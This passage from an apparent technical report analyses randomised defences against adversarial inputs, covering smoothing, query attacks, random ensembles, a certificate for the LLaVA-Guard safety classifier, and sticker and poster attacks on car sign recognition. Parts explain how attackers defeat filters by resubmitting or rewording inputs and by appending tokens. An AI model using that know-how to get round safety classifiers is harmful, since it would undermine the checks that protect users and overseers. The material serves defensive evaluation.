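Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They measured it on randomised smoothing with the CIFAR-10 test photographs. For each photograph, they ran 100,000 noisy copies through the base classifier, shuffled the answers, and divided them into groups of n. Each group's most common answer represented the system's response to one submission. They used the share of groups with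 a wrong answer to calculate how likely the system was to classify that photograph correctly N times in a row.

The randomised version's accuracy fell as the number of submissions rose. A version with fixed noise kept the same accuracy, because it got each photograph either always right or always wrong. The randomised version was less robust than the fixed one for every number of noisy copies tested, including the 100 that Cohen and colleagues used.

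The experiment probably understates the problem for a security filter. An attacker would first optimise the photographs to bring the vote close to even, but Lucas and colleagues resubmitted them without doing this. With groups of 100, each photograph also received only 1,000 votes. The experiment would therefore usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 submissions, which is often enough to matter when strangers can query the filter all day.

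Lucas and colleagues then asked whether fixing the noise makes a defence easier to attack in the ordinary way. They ran PGD against randomised and fixed-noise versions of three defences:

- For randomised smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once five or more copies voted. Lucas and colleagues credit the robustness to combining several answers from around the input, which does not require fresh noise.
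- The energy-based defence adds noise to an image and then moves the image towards what a trained model considers more typical of real data. The two versions performed almost identically at all four sizes of change that Lucas and colleagues compared.
- For DiffPure, the randomised version kept 88% accuracy under attack and the fixed version 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and with three patterns the accuracy matched that of the randomised version.

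Lucas and colleagues conclude that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness, and that designers should avoid it where possible. The DiffPure figures are the weakest support for this, because the stronger attack in *ADBM* reduced the fully random version's robustness to about 46%. Lucas and colleagues fixed only the noise that DiffPure adds at the start, whereas Liu and Wei fixed every random number and measured 23.7%. The tests differ in other ways, but together they suggest that fixing the noise and letting the attacker know it removes about half of DiffPure's robustness, rather than the quarter that Lucas and colleagues found.

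If the attacker gets a single attempt, fixed noise is the worse choice, with 67% accuracy against DiffPure's 88%. With repeated attempts, the better choice depends on whether DiffPure's errors are spread over all images or confined to a few. If DiffPure had an 88% chance of classifying any image correctly on each attempt, its accuracy over four attempts would be 0.88^4, or 60%, which is below the fixed version's 67%.

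Lucas and colleagues also argue that fixed noise lets a tester search by brute force for inputs that fool the system. They take a small slice of the possible changes to an image, in one to six dimensions, and try every point on a grid. If this search finds adversarial inputs that PGD misses, the defence is probably hiding them from gradient-based attacks rather than removing them.

One test of the grid used k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that earlier researchers had already broken. Of the images on which any of the methods could fool the model, a single run of PGD found 63% and the grid found 95%. On an undefended model, the figures were 92% and 98%. The grid covers only a tiny part of the space around an image, so it can show that an attack is weak but not that a defence is sound.

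### Attackers who learn from the answers

Randomness is more useful against an attacker who has to learn about the filter by querying it. Such an attacker changes a few pixels, submits the image, and keeps the change if the filter's score moved in the right direction. Each change moves the score only a little, so random variation can hide the movement.

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2024), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, tested randomised defences against the square attack, a standard benchmark for query-based attacks that alters random square patches of an image. A defence that adds Gaussian noise to each query had an accuracy of 53.5% on CIFAR-10 and 18.1% on ImageNet. Ali and colleagues replaced the noise with random rotation or random cropping and resizing. Against an attacker who had 100,000 queries and averaged over ten draws, these transformations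 were more accurate than noise by 0.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 9.4 on ImageNet and 1.6 on the smaller Tiny ImageNet. If the ImageNet baseline of 18.1% applies under those conditions, the better defence still misclassifies about seven in ten attacked images.

An attacker can counter the randomness by submitting each version several times and averaging the scores. Averaging k answers reduces the random variation by a factor of √k, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many queries. This slows the attacker down without stopping them. Making 100,000 queries takes 28 hours at one per second, but 27 years at ten per day, so the randomness protects a plant that limits submissions much better than it protects a public website. The plant can also hide the score and return only "accepted" or "blocked", which gives the attacker less information to average.

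The noise that slows an attacker who is learning how the filter behaves also helps one who resubmits the same input until it passes. A filter open to the public will usually face both kinds of attacker, and its designer has to know which is the greater threat.

### Choosing a model at random

Some researchers justify randomised defences with game theory. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose choice the opponent knows in advance always loses, so the best strategy is to choose at random. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, apply this idea to classifiers. They assume that the attacker knows the classifier and incurs a small penalty for attacking. They prove that no pairing of a deterministic classifier and an attack is stable, because at least one side can always do better by changing. They also show that a suitable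 random mixture of a given deterministic classifier and a second one, which is the best reply to the best attack on the first, has a lower expected error under attack than the first alone.

Their worked example shows why mixing helps. An attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on eight points. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial inputs, reduces this to seven. In the random mixture, two of the original eight attacks always work and the other six work half the time. Mixing also creates three new attacks, which work half the time. The expected number of successes is 2 + 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.5, which is lower than with adversarial training.

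The ranking changes if the attacker can try again, because nine of the attacks then have another chance. The expected number of points that the attacker fools at least once in N attempts is 2 + 9 × (1 − 0.5^N):

| Classifier | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Adversarial training | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Random mixture | 6.5 | 8.75 | 11 |

After two attempts, the mixture is the worst of the three. The theorem is correct, but it is about minimising expected error per draw. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that mixing enlarges the set of possible attacks while making each one work only part of the time. That trade-off is worthwhile if harm is proportional to the number of successful attacks, as it is for a spam filter. In a plant where one malicious file can do all the damage, a 5% failure rate per attempt is hardly better than 50% if the attacker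 can keep trying, so the designer needs to reduce the number of inputs that can succeed.

Random choice also makes more sense if attackers risk a penalty for failing. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) models a game between a defender and an attacker, in which the defender does best by picking a detection threshold at random. Someone uploading files from a disposable account doesn't have to weigh the odds of each attempt, unlike a smuggler who risks arrest at every crossing.

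Pinot and colleagues' experimental results have held up less well than their theorem. On CIFAR-10, their mixture kept 55% accuracy under an averaging attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this attack was too weak, even though it used the exact average over both models. For two models with straight decision boundaries, the averaged gradient points between the directions that would fool each of them. An attacker who follows it may run out of permitted distance before crossing either boundary, whereas one who moved straight towards one boundary would have fooled the filter whenever it drew that model.

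Their own attack takes the models one at a time and keeps a change if it does not raise the overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a small network and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, it reduced the mixture's accuracy from 61.1% to 40.7%. The single adversarially trained model scored 45.7% under ordinary PGD. The mixture also did worse than the single model on all five network designs and all four datasets they tested. When they varied the probability of drawing each model, the best policy was always to use only the first model.

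Dbouk and Shanbhag also gave the averaging attack ten random restarts, the usual way to strengthen an attack, but the models were slightly more accurate under attack than before. The restarts found inputs with a higher average loss (the score that training minimises), but these inputs fooled the models less often. A tester who relies on averaging alone could therefore approve a weak mixture even with perfect gradients and no sampling error.

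*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), by the same two researchers, gives limits on what such mixtures can achieve. A random mixture can't do worse than its worst member, a guarantee that a deterministic combination of the same models lacks. If η_k is the error rate of the k-th best of M models under attack, the mixture's error rate is at least the smallest value of η_k/k. For three models that each fail on 60% of attacked inputs, this lower limit is 20%. The mixture can reach it only if the three models are vulnerable on the same inputs but to different changes. An attacker can then pick a change that fools one model and resubmit it until the filter draws that model, which returns the failure rate to 60%.

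An example from Yang and Chen's work on spam and intrusion filters shows how easily a designer can credit randomness with a benefit that comes from a stricter acceptance rule. A spammer can get past one decision tree by changing one feature of an email, such as the share of dollar signs, but needs two changes to get past a majority of three trees. If the filter draws two trees at random and accepts an email only when both agree, the spammer needs three. The same two trees would also require three changes if the filter used them every time.

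Later theory has weakened the general case for randomness, at least for filters. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions under which a random mixture outperforms the models it draws from. It also shows that, when there are only two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as any given randomised one, and it describes where to look for that classifier when the randomised one uses a random mixture or added noise.

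A randomised filter that only accepts or blocks files can be replaced by a deterministic one that does at least as well and gives the same answer every time. Suppose an attacker can lower the probability that the randomised filter blocks a certain malicious file to 0.7, but no further. The filter then fails on that file 30% of the time. A deterministic filter that blocks a file whenever its blocking probability is above a set threshold fails only if the threshold is 0.7 or higher, which is the case for 30% of thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning applies to harmless files that an attacker wants blocked. Since the thresholds do as well on average as the randomised filter, at least one of them must do as well or better on the whole set of files.

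The argument does not hold for more than two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study that case and concludes that randomness can play a crucial role. A plant that sorts files into twenty families of malware might therefore benefit from randomness, but the argument still applies to its decision to accept or block a file, which has only two outcomes.

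### Making repeated attempts less useful

The deterministic filter in that argument needs the exact blocking probability for each file, which nobody can compute for a neural network. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) offers a substitute in which the designer draws a set of random samples once, before deployment, and the classifier takes a majority vote over those same samples for every input. With enough samples, this deterministic classifier's error rate under attack is closely related to that of the randomised original.

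The number of samples has to grow with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker. The logarithm grows slowly, but the number of options is very large. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to 8 levels in either direction, the natural logarithm of the number of possible changes is about 8,700. The plant would need thousands of samples for every decision.

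A smaller fixed set of noise samples takes less computation, but Lucas and colleagues point out that smoothing loses its certificate when the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it. An attacker who finds a file that gets through can also use it at every site with the same noise. Each plant could keep its own noise secret, but a deterministic filter is easier to learn about by querying. Lucas and colleagues leave open how much an attacker loses by not knowing the noise.

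Another option is to derive the noise from a secret key and the submission itself, for example by passing both through a cryptographic hash function and using the result as the random seed. The same file then always gets the same answer, two plants with different keys use different noise, and an attacker without the key cannot predict either. However, the attacker can get a new draw by changing a single byte. If 100 harmless variations of our 60% file each have the same 2.7% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 94%, as before. Instructions to a language model are particularly easy to vary because a request can be worded in so many ways.

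The designer can reduce this by deriving the noise from a simplified version of the submission, without the features that do not affect what it does, such as spacing or unused bytes. Attackers can then look for variations that the simplification misses. If the filter instead used one secret set of noise for all inputs, two nearly identical files would usually get the same answer, but attackers could learn about the noise because it stays the same.

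The filter can also block every submission on which the vote is close. Under the prediction procedure in Cohen and colleagues' paper, with 100 copies and α at 0.001, an answer needs at least 67 votes. Our 60% file would then get through about once in 20 million attempts. An attacker who brings the expected vote to an even split would get through about once in 2,300 attempts, or with a 35% chance over 1,000 attempts. The designer should therefore set α for the whole campaign rather than for one decision. To keep the total chance below 0.1% over 1,000 submissions, α has to be about one in a million. A smaller α requires more copies per vote or blocks more harmless submissions, and it doesn't stop files that the smoothed classifier itself gets wrong.

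A limit on submissions works only if the failure rate per attempt is already low. To keep the attacker's total chance below 1%, the plant could allow about 450 submissions of the 70% file in the table above, but not even one of the 60% file. The limit also has to cover everything one attacker can send, through any number of accounts.

A filter that remembers past submissions can easily handle exact repeats by looking up its earlier answer. Stateful defences also try to recognise new submissions that resemble earlier ones. Ali, Azad and colleagues examined three such defences in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and found all three vulnerable, although their designers had reported that a leading attack never succeeded. Attacks on one of them succeeded 75.5% of the time when the attacker could restart 22 times and make fairly large changes, and 39%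 of the time when the attacker kept to the limit its designers had used.

Some weaknesses of filters that store past queries are practical. One system clears its records every 24 hours to limit their growth, so an attacker can stop when detected and resume later. Its designers estimated that an attack would still take 333 days on average, but industrial equipment often runs for decades. Another system needs about 95 gigabytes to store 100 queries from each of a million users, and its designers had not measured how often it raises false alarms. An attacker can also spread an attack across many accounts.

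Adding random cropping to these systems reduced attack success by up to 26.5%. This is a reasonable use of randomness because cropping makes each query less informative, while the memory limits how many queries the attacker can make. If the filter also returns its stored answer to an exact repeat, an attacker can't get a different result by sending the same file again.

### A certificate for changes to text and images together

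An attacker targeting the plant's second filter can also change the instruction and the image at the same time. A certificate for either one assumes that the other stays the same, so neither certificate covers this attack.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a certificate that covers combined changes to text and images. They tested it on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels content safe or unsafe according to a written policy, using 400 examples in which the text and the image are each harmless alone but unsafe together. The attacker may add up to d tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of the text and change the image by up to a set Euclidean distance. The defence replaces each added token with a random one with probability 25% and adds Gaussian noise to the image. It then estimates the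 probability that LLaVA-Guard answers "unsafe". The certificate gives a lower bound on that probability under any combination of changes within the attacker's limits.

Content counts as certified if the probability stays above a threshold τ. If the attacker changes only the image, the radius is

R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)),

where p_A is now the probability of an "unsafe" answer before the attack. With τ at one half, this is the ordinary smoothing formula. Delattre and colleagues set τ at 0.000046, for which Φ⁻¹(τ) is about −3.9. If σ is 1 and LLaVA-Guard labels half the noisy copies unsafe, the radius is 3.9, whereas a majority vote would give a radius of zero.

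The low threshold explains much of the size of the certificates. On 100 examples for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, the joint method's average image radius was 3.76 with one added token, compared with 3.99 for a certificate covering the image alone. The joint method certified 3.07 added tokens on average, and almost nothing once the attacker could add five or more. An attacker who types instructions to a language model can easily add more than five. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average number of tokens certified fell to 0.33.

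The certificate covers the underlying probability of an "unsafe" answer, but a live filter has to decide from a sample. At the edge of the certified region, LLaVA-Guard might label only about one in 22,000 noisy copies unsafe. A filter that checked 10,000 copies and blocked the content if any were labelled unsafe would still accept it 63% of the time, and an attacker could resubmit the content to get a new sample each time. Blocking it 95% of the time would require about 65,000 copies. Smoothing the image alone took Delattre and colleagues 156 seconds for 10,000 copies on a high-end graphics processor, so 65,000 would take about 17 minutes per submission. The filter would also block harmless content if even one copy were labelled unsafe.

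Delattre and colleagues also attacked 20 examples within the certified limits. By their interpretation, the attacks raised the probability of a "safe" answer to about 74%, far below the 99.995% needed to break the certificate. But at that rate, a plant that checked only one noisy copy per submission to save time would accept the attack about three times in four.

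## A road vehicle that reads signs in real time

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't have to act again to get another try, as they would have to resend the file to the plant's filter, because every passing car photographs the sign dozens of times and classifies each photograph.

An imaginary car travels at 50 km/h with a camera that records 30 frames a second. The car can read a stop sign from 42 metres away, so the sign stays in view for three seconds, or 90 frames. In each frame, a detector finds the sign and draws a box around it, and a classifier identifies the sign in the box. A tracker links the box to the same sign in earlier frames. The planner combines the results, checks them against a map if the car has one, and decides whether to brake.

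The planner can't wait for all 90 frames. A gentle stop from 50 km/h takes about 32 metres, which leaves 10 metres, or about 20 frames, before braking must start. An emergency stop takes about 12 metres, which leaves roughly 64 frames.

A car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic, and if it brakes hard for a sign that isn't there, the car behind may run into it. False alarms are therefore more dangerous on the road than at the plant, where blocking a harmless file was usually just a nuisance.

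### Attacks on production cars

Most physical attacks on sign recognition have targeted models that researchers trained or downloaded. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four recent car models from leading US brands. The attacks use printed stickers to hide stop and speed-limit signs from the recognition software. The cars' software is closed, so the researchers designed the stickers against two open models and tested whether they fooled the cars. They drove towards each sign three times, at 5 miles an hour, on a rooftop car park.

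Of 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one model to another. Both successful stickers hid the stop sign from the same car. Three runs per combination is very few, since an attack that works half the time will fail all three in one case out of eight.

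Wang and colleagues think that much of the gap comes from the cars' memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, whereas a fake sign only has to work once. If the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch j with probability f_j, then

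P(hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

P(fake sign accepted) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and gets a fake one accepted 97% of the time. An average over frames would give 50% for both.

When Wang and colleagues rescored the hiding attacks this way, one that hid the sign in 56.8% of frames scored only 6.6%. It worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would read the sign and remember it. But the new score makes the car look safer than it is. Even an emergency stop from 50 km/h takes 12 metres, so a car that first reads a stop sign at 8 metres still enters the junction, yet it is counted as having resisted the attack.

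Fake signs have worked much better on production cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that a car reads as a road sign but that look to people like a logo or street art. Making one took 27 minutes. They tested cars from two leading brands on a sunny afternoon, with the poster in front of the car or to one side, and drove past ten times in each set-up. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. Only 21% of people in a survey took the images for real signs.

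An experimenter read these results off the dashboard, so they show that the cars recognised a false sign but not that they braked for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a driving simulator, where the car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs and never for the fake signs from earlier attacks. The car could recognise the new posters from 30 metres away, but it could recognise one of the earlier designs only from about 15 metres, too late to affect its driving.

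Neither team could install a defence in the cars. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a defence that does not use randomness on photographs of a real speed-limit sign with stickers over about 19% of its surface. Four ordinary classifiers got 6 of 16 cases right, and the defended versions got 12. The sample is small, and the stickers were not designed to fool the defended models. All the photographs were taken from less than five metres away, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second.

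An attacker can also change the image while the car is driving. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle in front of the victim displays patches and updates them according to how the victim responds. In simulation, it led the victim to a destination the attacker chose on 34 of 39 routes. The attacker prepares the patches in advance and only chooses among them on the road, so fresh noise might slow this attack less than one that has to learn from the car's reactions.

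### Ninety chances to misread a sign

Suppose fresh noise makes our car misread each frame with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and that it always mistakes the sign for the same wrong one. The chance of at least one misread in 90 frames is 1 − 0.95^90, or about 99%, so a car that acts on each frame separately will almost certainly make a mistake. If the car instead takes a majority vote over the 90 frames, the chance that it settles on the wrong sign is about 10⁻³⁵.

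Errors on the road tend to come in runs, as they did for the warehouse truck. The table keeps the 5% error rate but changes how the errors cluster:

| The car acts on | Independent errors | Same result within each second | Same result in all 90 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misread frame | 99% | 14% | 5% |
| Three misread frames in a row | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| A misread majority | About 10⁻³⁵ | 0.7% | 5% |

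When errors cluster on the same signs, a car that acts on a single frame misreads fewer signs for the same number of errors. But clustering makes voting across frames less reliable, because a mistake repeated in 30 frames counts as 30 votes.

The value of drawing new noise for each frame therefore depends on how the rest of the car uses the readings. If the noise stays fixed and the view barely changes, a bad noise pattern can cause the same error in frame after frame. New noise interrupts these repeated errors, so a vote across frames can outweigh them. But if one misread frame is enough to trigger the brakes, each new draw gives the attacker another chance, as resubmitting a file did at the plant.

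If a car stores the signs it detects, fresh noise in each frame helps it register real signs that are partly hidden, but also helps fake signs register. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign in 95% of frames, the noise makes the frames independent, and the car stores a sign after one good frame. The car then stores the stop sign in 99% of approaches, but it also stores a fake sign that fools 5% of frames just as often. The designer could require three readings in a row, which adds a delay of two frames, or about a metre of travel. The fake sign would then register in only about 1% of approaches, but so would a real sign that is visible in 5% of frames.

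Fresh noise also can't make errors independent if the sticker causes them. If a sticker raises the misread rate to 60% in every frame, a majority vote over 90 frames is wrong about 97% of the time, even though the noise is drawn independently for each frame. Voting helps only while the error rate for this sign, in this light and with this sticker, stays below one half.

Attackers who print physical patterns already use averaging attacks, because a pattern has to work from many distances and angles. Ma and colleagues average over such variations when they design their posters. An attacker with a copy of the model could include the car's random noise in the average with little extra work.

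The vote also protects only the parts of the car that use it. *AD²* (2026) tests driving systems in which a neural network turns camera images directly into driving commands. In a simulator, these systems drove significantly worse when only some of the frames were disturbed. However, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work showing that attacks that cause more than 70% misdetection can still fail to affect a full driving system with tracking, planning and control. Without a test of the whole car, the error rate per frame can therefore overstate or understate an attack's effect on driving.

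### Why stickers and shadows fall outside the certificate

A certificate from randomised smoothing covers changes to the image up to some Euclidean distance. With 100,000 noisy copies and a noise standard deviation of 0.5 times the brightness range, that distance is at most about 1.9. Suppose the sign takes up 100 by 100 pixels in the frame, and stickers covering 19% of it change each colour value there by half the brightness range. The stickers then change the image by a distance of √5,700 × 0.5, or about 38. Even when the sign is far away and only 20 pixels across, the change is 7.5. Certifying a distance of 38 would require noise with a standard deviation of about ten times the full brightness range, which would make any sign unreadable.

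Changes that nobody would consider an attack are also too large. A shadow that darkens the whole 100-pixel sign by a tenth of the range moves the image by 17. Shifting a single 100-pixel black-and-white edge by one pixel moves it by the same amount, and this happens constantly as the car moves.

Attackers have used light as well as stickers. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) surveys studies of sunlight, headlights, torches and shadows, along with reflective patches that take effect at night. It also covers GhostStripe, an attack that disrupts the camera's image but is invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) classes projector and laser attacks as ones that work without access to the model. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes an attack that puts printed patches along the edge of a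 sign, away from the numbers and arrows that drivers look at.

The certificate also applies to the image that the camera took, which already includes the sticker. If the sticker makes the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, it may label most noisy copies the same way, and the car can report a large certified radius for the wrong answer. A more effective sticker could then increase the trust that a driver or engineer places in the car, if they read the radius as a measure of confidence.

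Researchers have extended smoothing to other kinds of change, including some geometric transformations of the image. A designer who can state in advance how far a sign may rotate could use a certificate that covers rotations up to that limit. The certificate would not cover a sticker, or the combined changes in distance, angle and light that occur as a vehicle approaches a sign.

### What 30 frames a second costs

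Classifying each frame by a vote over 100 noisy copies takes 3,000 model runs a second for one camera at 30 frames a second. Certifying every frame with 100,000 copies would take 3 million runs a second. If each run takes 5 milliseconds and the runs happen one after another, 100 copies take half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. Running the copies in parallel is faster but needs a bigger processor and more power.

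The designer could save computing by adding noise only to the small image inside the detector's box, but this leaves the detector open to hiding attacks. The designer could also classify one noisy copy of each frame and vote across frames, which takes no more computing than running the classifier without a defence. The car then gets up to 90 votes on the sign but no certificate, because the copies come from different images.

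Three methods published in 2026 reduce the computation needed for certification. Laplace-bridged smoothing, from Lin and colleagues, runs the network once and calculates how small changes to the input would affect the network's internal features. It uses this to approximate the spread of class scores that noise would produce, then draws 100,000 samples from a simple formula for that spread instead of running the network 100,000 times.

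On a Jetson Orin Nano, the time to certify one image fell from 91.8 to 2.8 seconds with a large network and from 33.3 to 1.2 seconds with a small one. On a Raspberry Pi 4, it fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds with one small network and from 240.2 to 0.9 seconds with another. The images were only 32 pixels across, and even the shortest time, 0.9 seconds, is 27 frames. At that rate, our car would get about three certificates per sign and travel more than 12 metres while waiting for each one.

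The guarantee is a bigger problem because the statistical bound covers error from the low-compute samples but not from the approximation that produced them. Lin and colleagues prove that the approximation error is small when noise barely changes the scores, but they don't give a number that a designer could subtract from the radius.

Their results suggest the error can be large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, direct sampling certified the right class on 8.4% of images, while their method certified it on 85.4%. Direct sampling with 100,000 noisy copies is accurate to within about half a percentage point. So for roughly three-quarters of the images, their method reported that most noisy copies would get the right class, but direct sampling did not confirm this. The certificates appear to describe the approximation rather than the network that would run in the car.

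Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, train a second network, the surrogate, to predict how the noisy copies would vote. They then compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of images and choose a safety margin δ that covers most of its overestimates. If the surrogate predicts a winning share of q, the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

For example, a prediction of 0.95 with a margin of 0.05 and noise of 0.25 gives a radius of 0.32.

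One run of the surrogate replaces 10,000 runs of the original network, and the share of images both classified correctly and certified stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the share with full sampling. After at most about 100,000 images, preparing and running the surrogate takes less computation than full sampling. Our car would process that many images in less than an hour.

For both RRISE and ordinary sampling, the main comparison allowed a 25% chance that the bound on a given image was wrong. At 30 frames a second, that permits seven or eight wrong bounds every second. Park and colleagues also tried limits as low as 1%.

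The guarantee depends on the images on the road resembling the ones used to set the margin, and an attacked image may not resemble them. A stricter limit would not fix this. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which would keep its answer if someone changed the image slightly, but the car gets its answer from the surrogate, a single ordinary network without noise. An attacker can target the surrogate directly, and it may then give a wrong answer with a large radius.

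The proxy certificates from Zargarbashi and colleagues handle this better, because their average guarantee covers attacked images as long as the originals resemble the calibration set. In their ImageNet test, the attacker could move an image by only 0.14. The faster version needs 51 model runs per image. A second version uses the full procedure whenever the faster check rejects an image, and needs 829 runs on average.

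| Method | Work per image | At 30 frames a second | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick vote | 100 runs | 3,000 runs | The predicted class, without a radius |
| Full smoothing, as in Zargarbashi and colleagues | 2,000 runs | 60,000 runs | Each image separately |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 0.9 to 2.8 seconds on small computers | Too slow | An approximation of the smoothed classifier |
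| RRISE | 1 run | 30 runs | An average over images like the calibration set |
| Proxy alone | 51 runs | 1,530 runs | An average that allows for small attacks |
| Proxy with full check | 829 runs on average | About 25,000 runs on average | An average that allows for small attacks |

A guarantee that holds only on average is poorly suited to a car, because its images come in sequences. A 5% limit on wrongly approved answers allows either scattered frame failures, which a vote across frames would fix, or failure on every frame for one sign in twenty. Calibration on separate photographs doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

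The running time of the version with the full check also varies from image to image. An average of 829 runs implies that about four in ten images need the full 2,000. An attacker who makes the quick check reject every frame could more than double the computing load as the car approaches the sign.

### Predicting what other drivers will do

A car also has to predict where other road users will go. Smoothing can't take a vote over classes here, so it usually averages the predictions. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an oncoming car that may turn left in front of ours or wait for us to pass. The average of the two is a path the other driver would never take, such as stopping halfway across our lane.

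The method groups similar predictions, removes the outliers from each group, and averages the rest of the group. It guarantees a minimum probability that the prediction stays within specified regions when the input changes by up to a given distance. On data from a driving simulator, its predictions were 27% closer to the true distribution than those of earlier smoothing, measured by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to match the true distribution.

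The smoothed predictor still picks one group at random, in proportion to its size. If 30% of the noisy predictions have the other car turning first, a planner that takes a single draw will leave out that possibility 70% of the time. The planner needs to receive all the groups, including small ones that would lead to a collision.

### Standards and the tests that follow from them

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a car's design can't cope with a situation, even though nothing in the car has broken. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, such as low sun behind a sign, and reduce the risk from both known and undiscovered ones. Deliberate attacks fall under the cybersecurity engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434. A shadow on a sign therefore comes under ISO 21448 if a tree casts it and ISO/SAE 21434 if it comes from an attacker's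 cardboard cut-out. A randomised defence affects both cases, because noise meant to stop attackers can also make ordinary signs harder to read in fog.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to the AI components themselves. Developers derive each component's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, show that their data represent the conditions of use, and assemble the evidence into an assurance argument. For a randomised sign reader, that means specifying the noise level, the number of copies and the voting rule along with the network, and retesting after any change to them.

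UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires an independently assessed safety case, and measurements taken in service that show whether the safety case still holds. One useful measurement would be how often the sign reader abstains at each location. If many cars suddenly start abstaining at one junction, somebody should inspect the sign there.

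These standards call for an argument suited to the vehicle but set no minimum score for a randomised defence, so the developer has to choose the tests. At 130 km/h, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 3.6 metres to the stopping distance, so timing tests should measure the slowest response as well as the average. They should run on the car's own computer when it is hot and busy with other tasks. The testers should also try to slow the defence down, for instance by showing it signs that make the proxy's quick check fail.

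In closed-loop simulation, the car's steering and braking change what the camera records next, so testers can observe whether an error grows or disappears. They should repeat each scenario many times with new random draws, since one run tests only one sequence of noise. They also need to compare the defended car with the same car without noise. If both brake too late, the defence has not solved the problem, even if the defended car reads more frames correctly.

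Tests on a track then check the simulator against real cameras, printed stickers and real light. They should cover hidden and fake signs at the speeds the car will drive, rather than at 5 miles an hour. They should record where the car stops as well as what the dashboard shows. The attacking team should have a copy of the car's software, as with any product attackers can buy and study.

Abstention needs separate tests at driving speed. The car can ignore one unreadable frame, but a sticker might make it abstain on all 90. Handing control to the driver may take longer than the three seconds available. The car could slow down until it can read the sign, but on a motorway this would let anyone with a sticker create a hazard. It could also rely on its map, but the map may not show temporary roadworks signs.

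Testers can force abstentions of increasing length at each permitted speed and find the longest one that the car handles safely. If our car can cope with 15 consecutive unreadable frames at 50 km/h, the attacking team should try to design a sticker that causes 16.

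## An aircraft function with a very low permitted failure rate

A car that cannot read a sign can slow down, but an aircraft about to land has to touch down or climb away.

A hypothetical airliner has a camera in its nose and a landing aid that decides ten times a second whether the runway ahead is clear or blocked. The autopilot continues the landing while the answer is "clear". If the answer is "blocked", or if the aid abstains for too long, the autopilot breaks off the approach and climbs (a go-around). The aid uses randomised smoothing and draws fresh random noise for each decision. At 70 metres a second, the aircraft travels 7 metres between decisions.

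A false "blocked" wastes fuel and gives the crew more work. A false "clear" could put the aircraft into a vehicle on the runway.

### How aviation sets its limits

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures into five classes by the harm they could do. Failures in the lowest class have no effect on safety. The table describes the other four classes, with the approximate limits that Sassofia (2021), a training firm, lists for them.

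| Class | Effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | No figure, may happen several times in an aircraft's life |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
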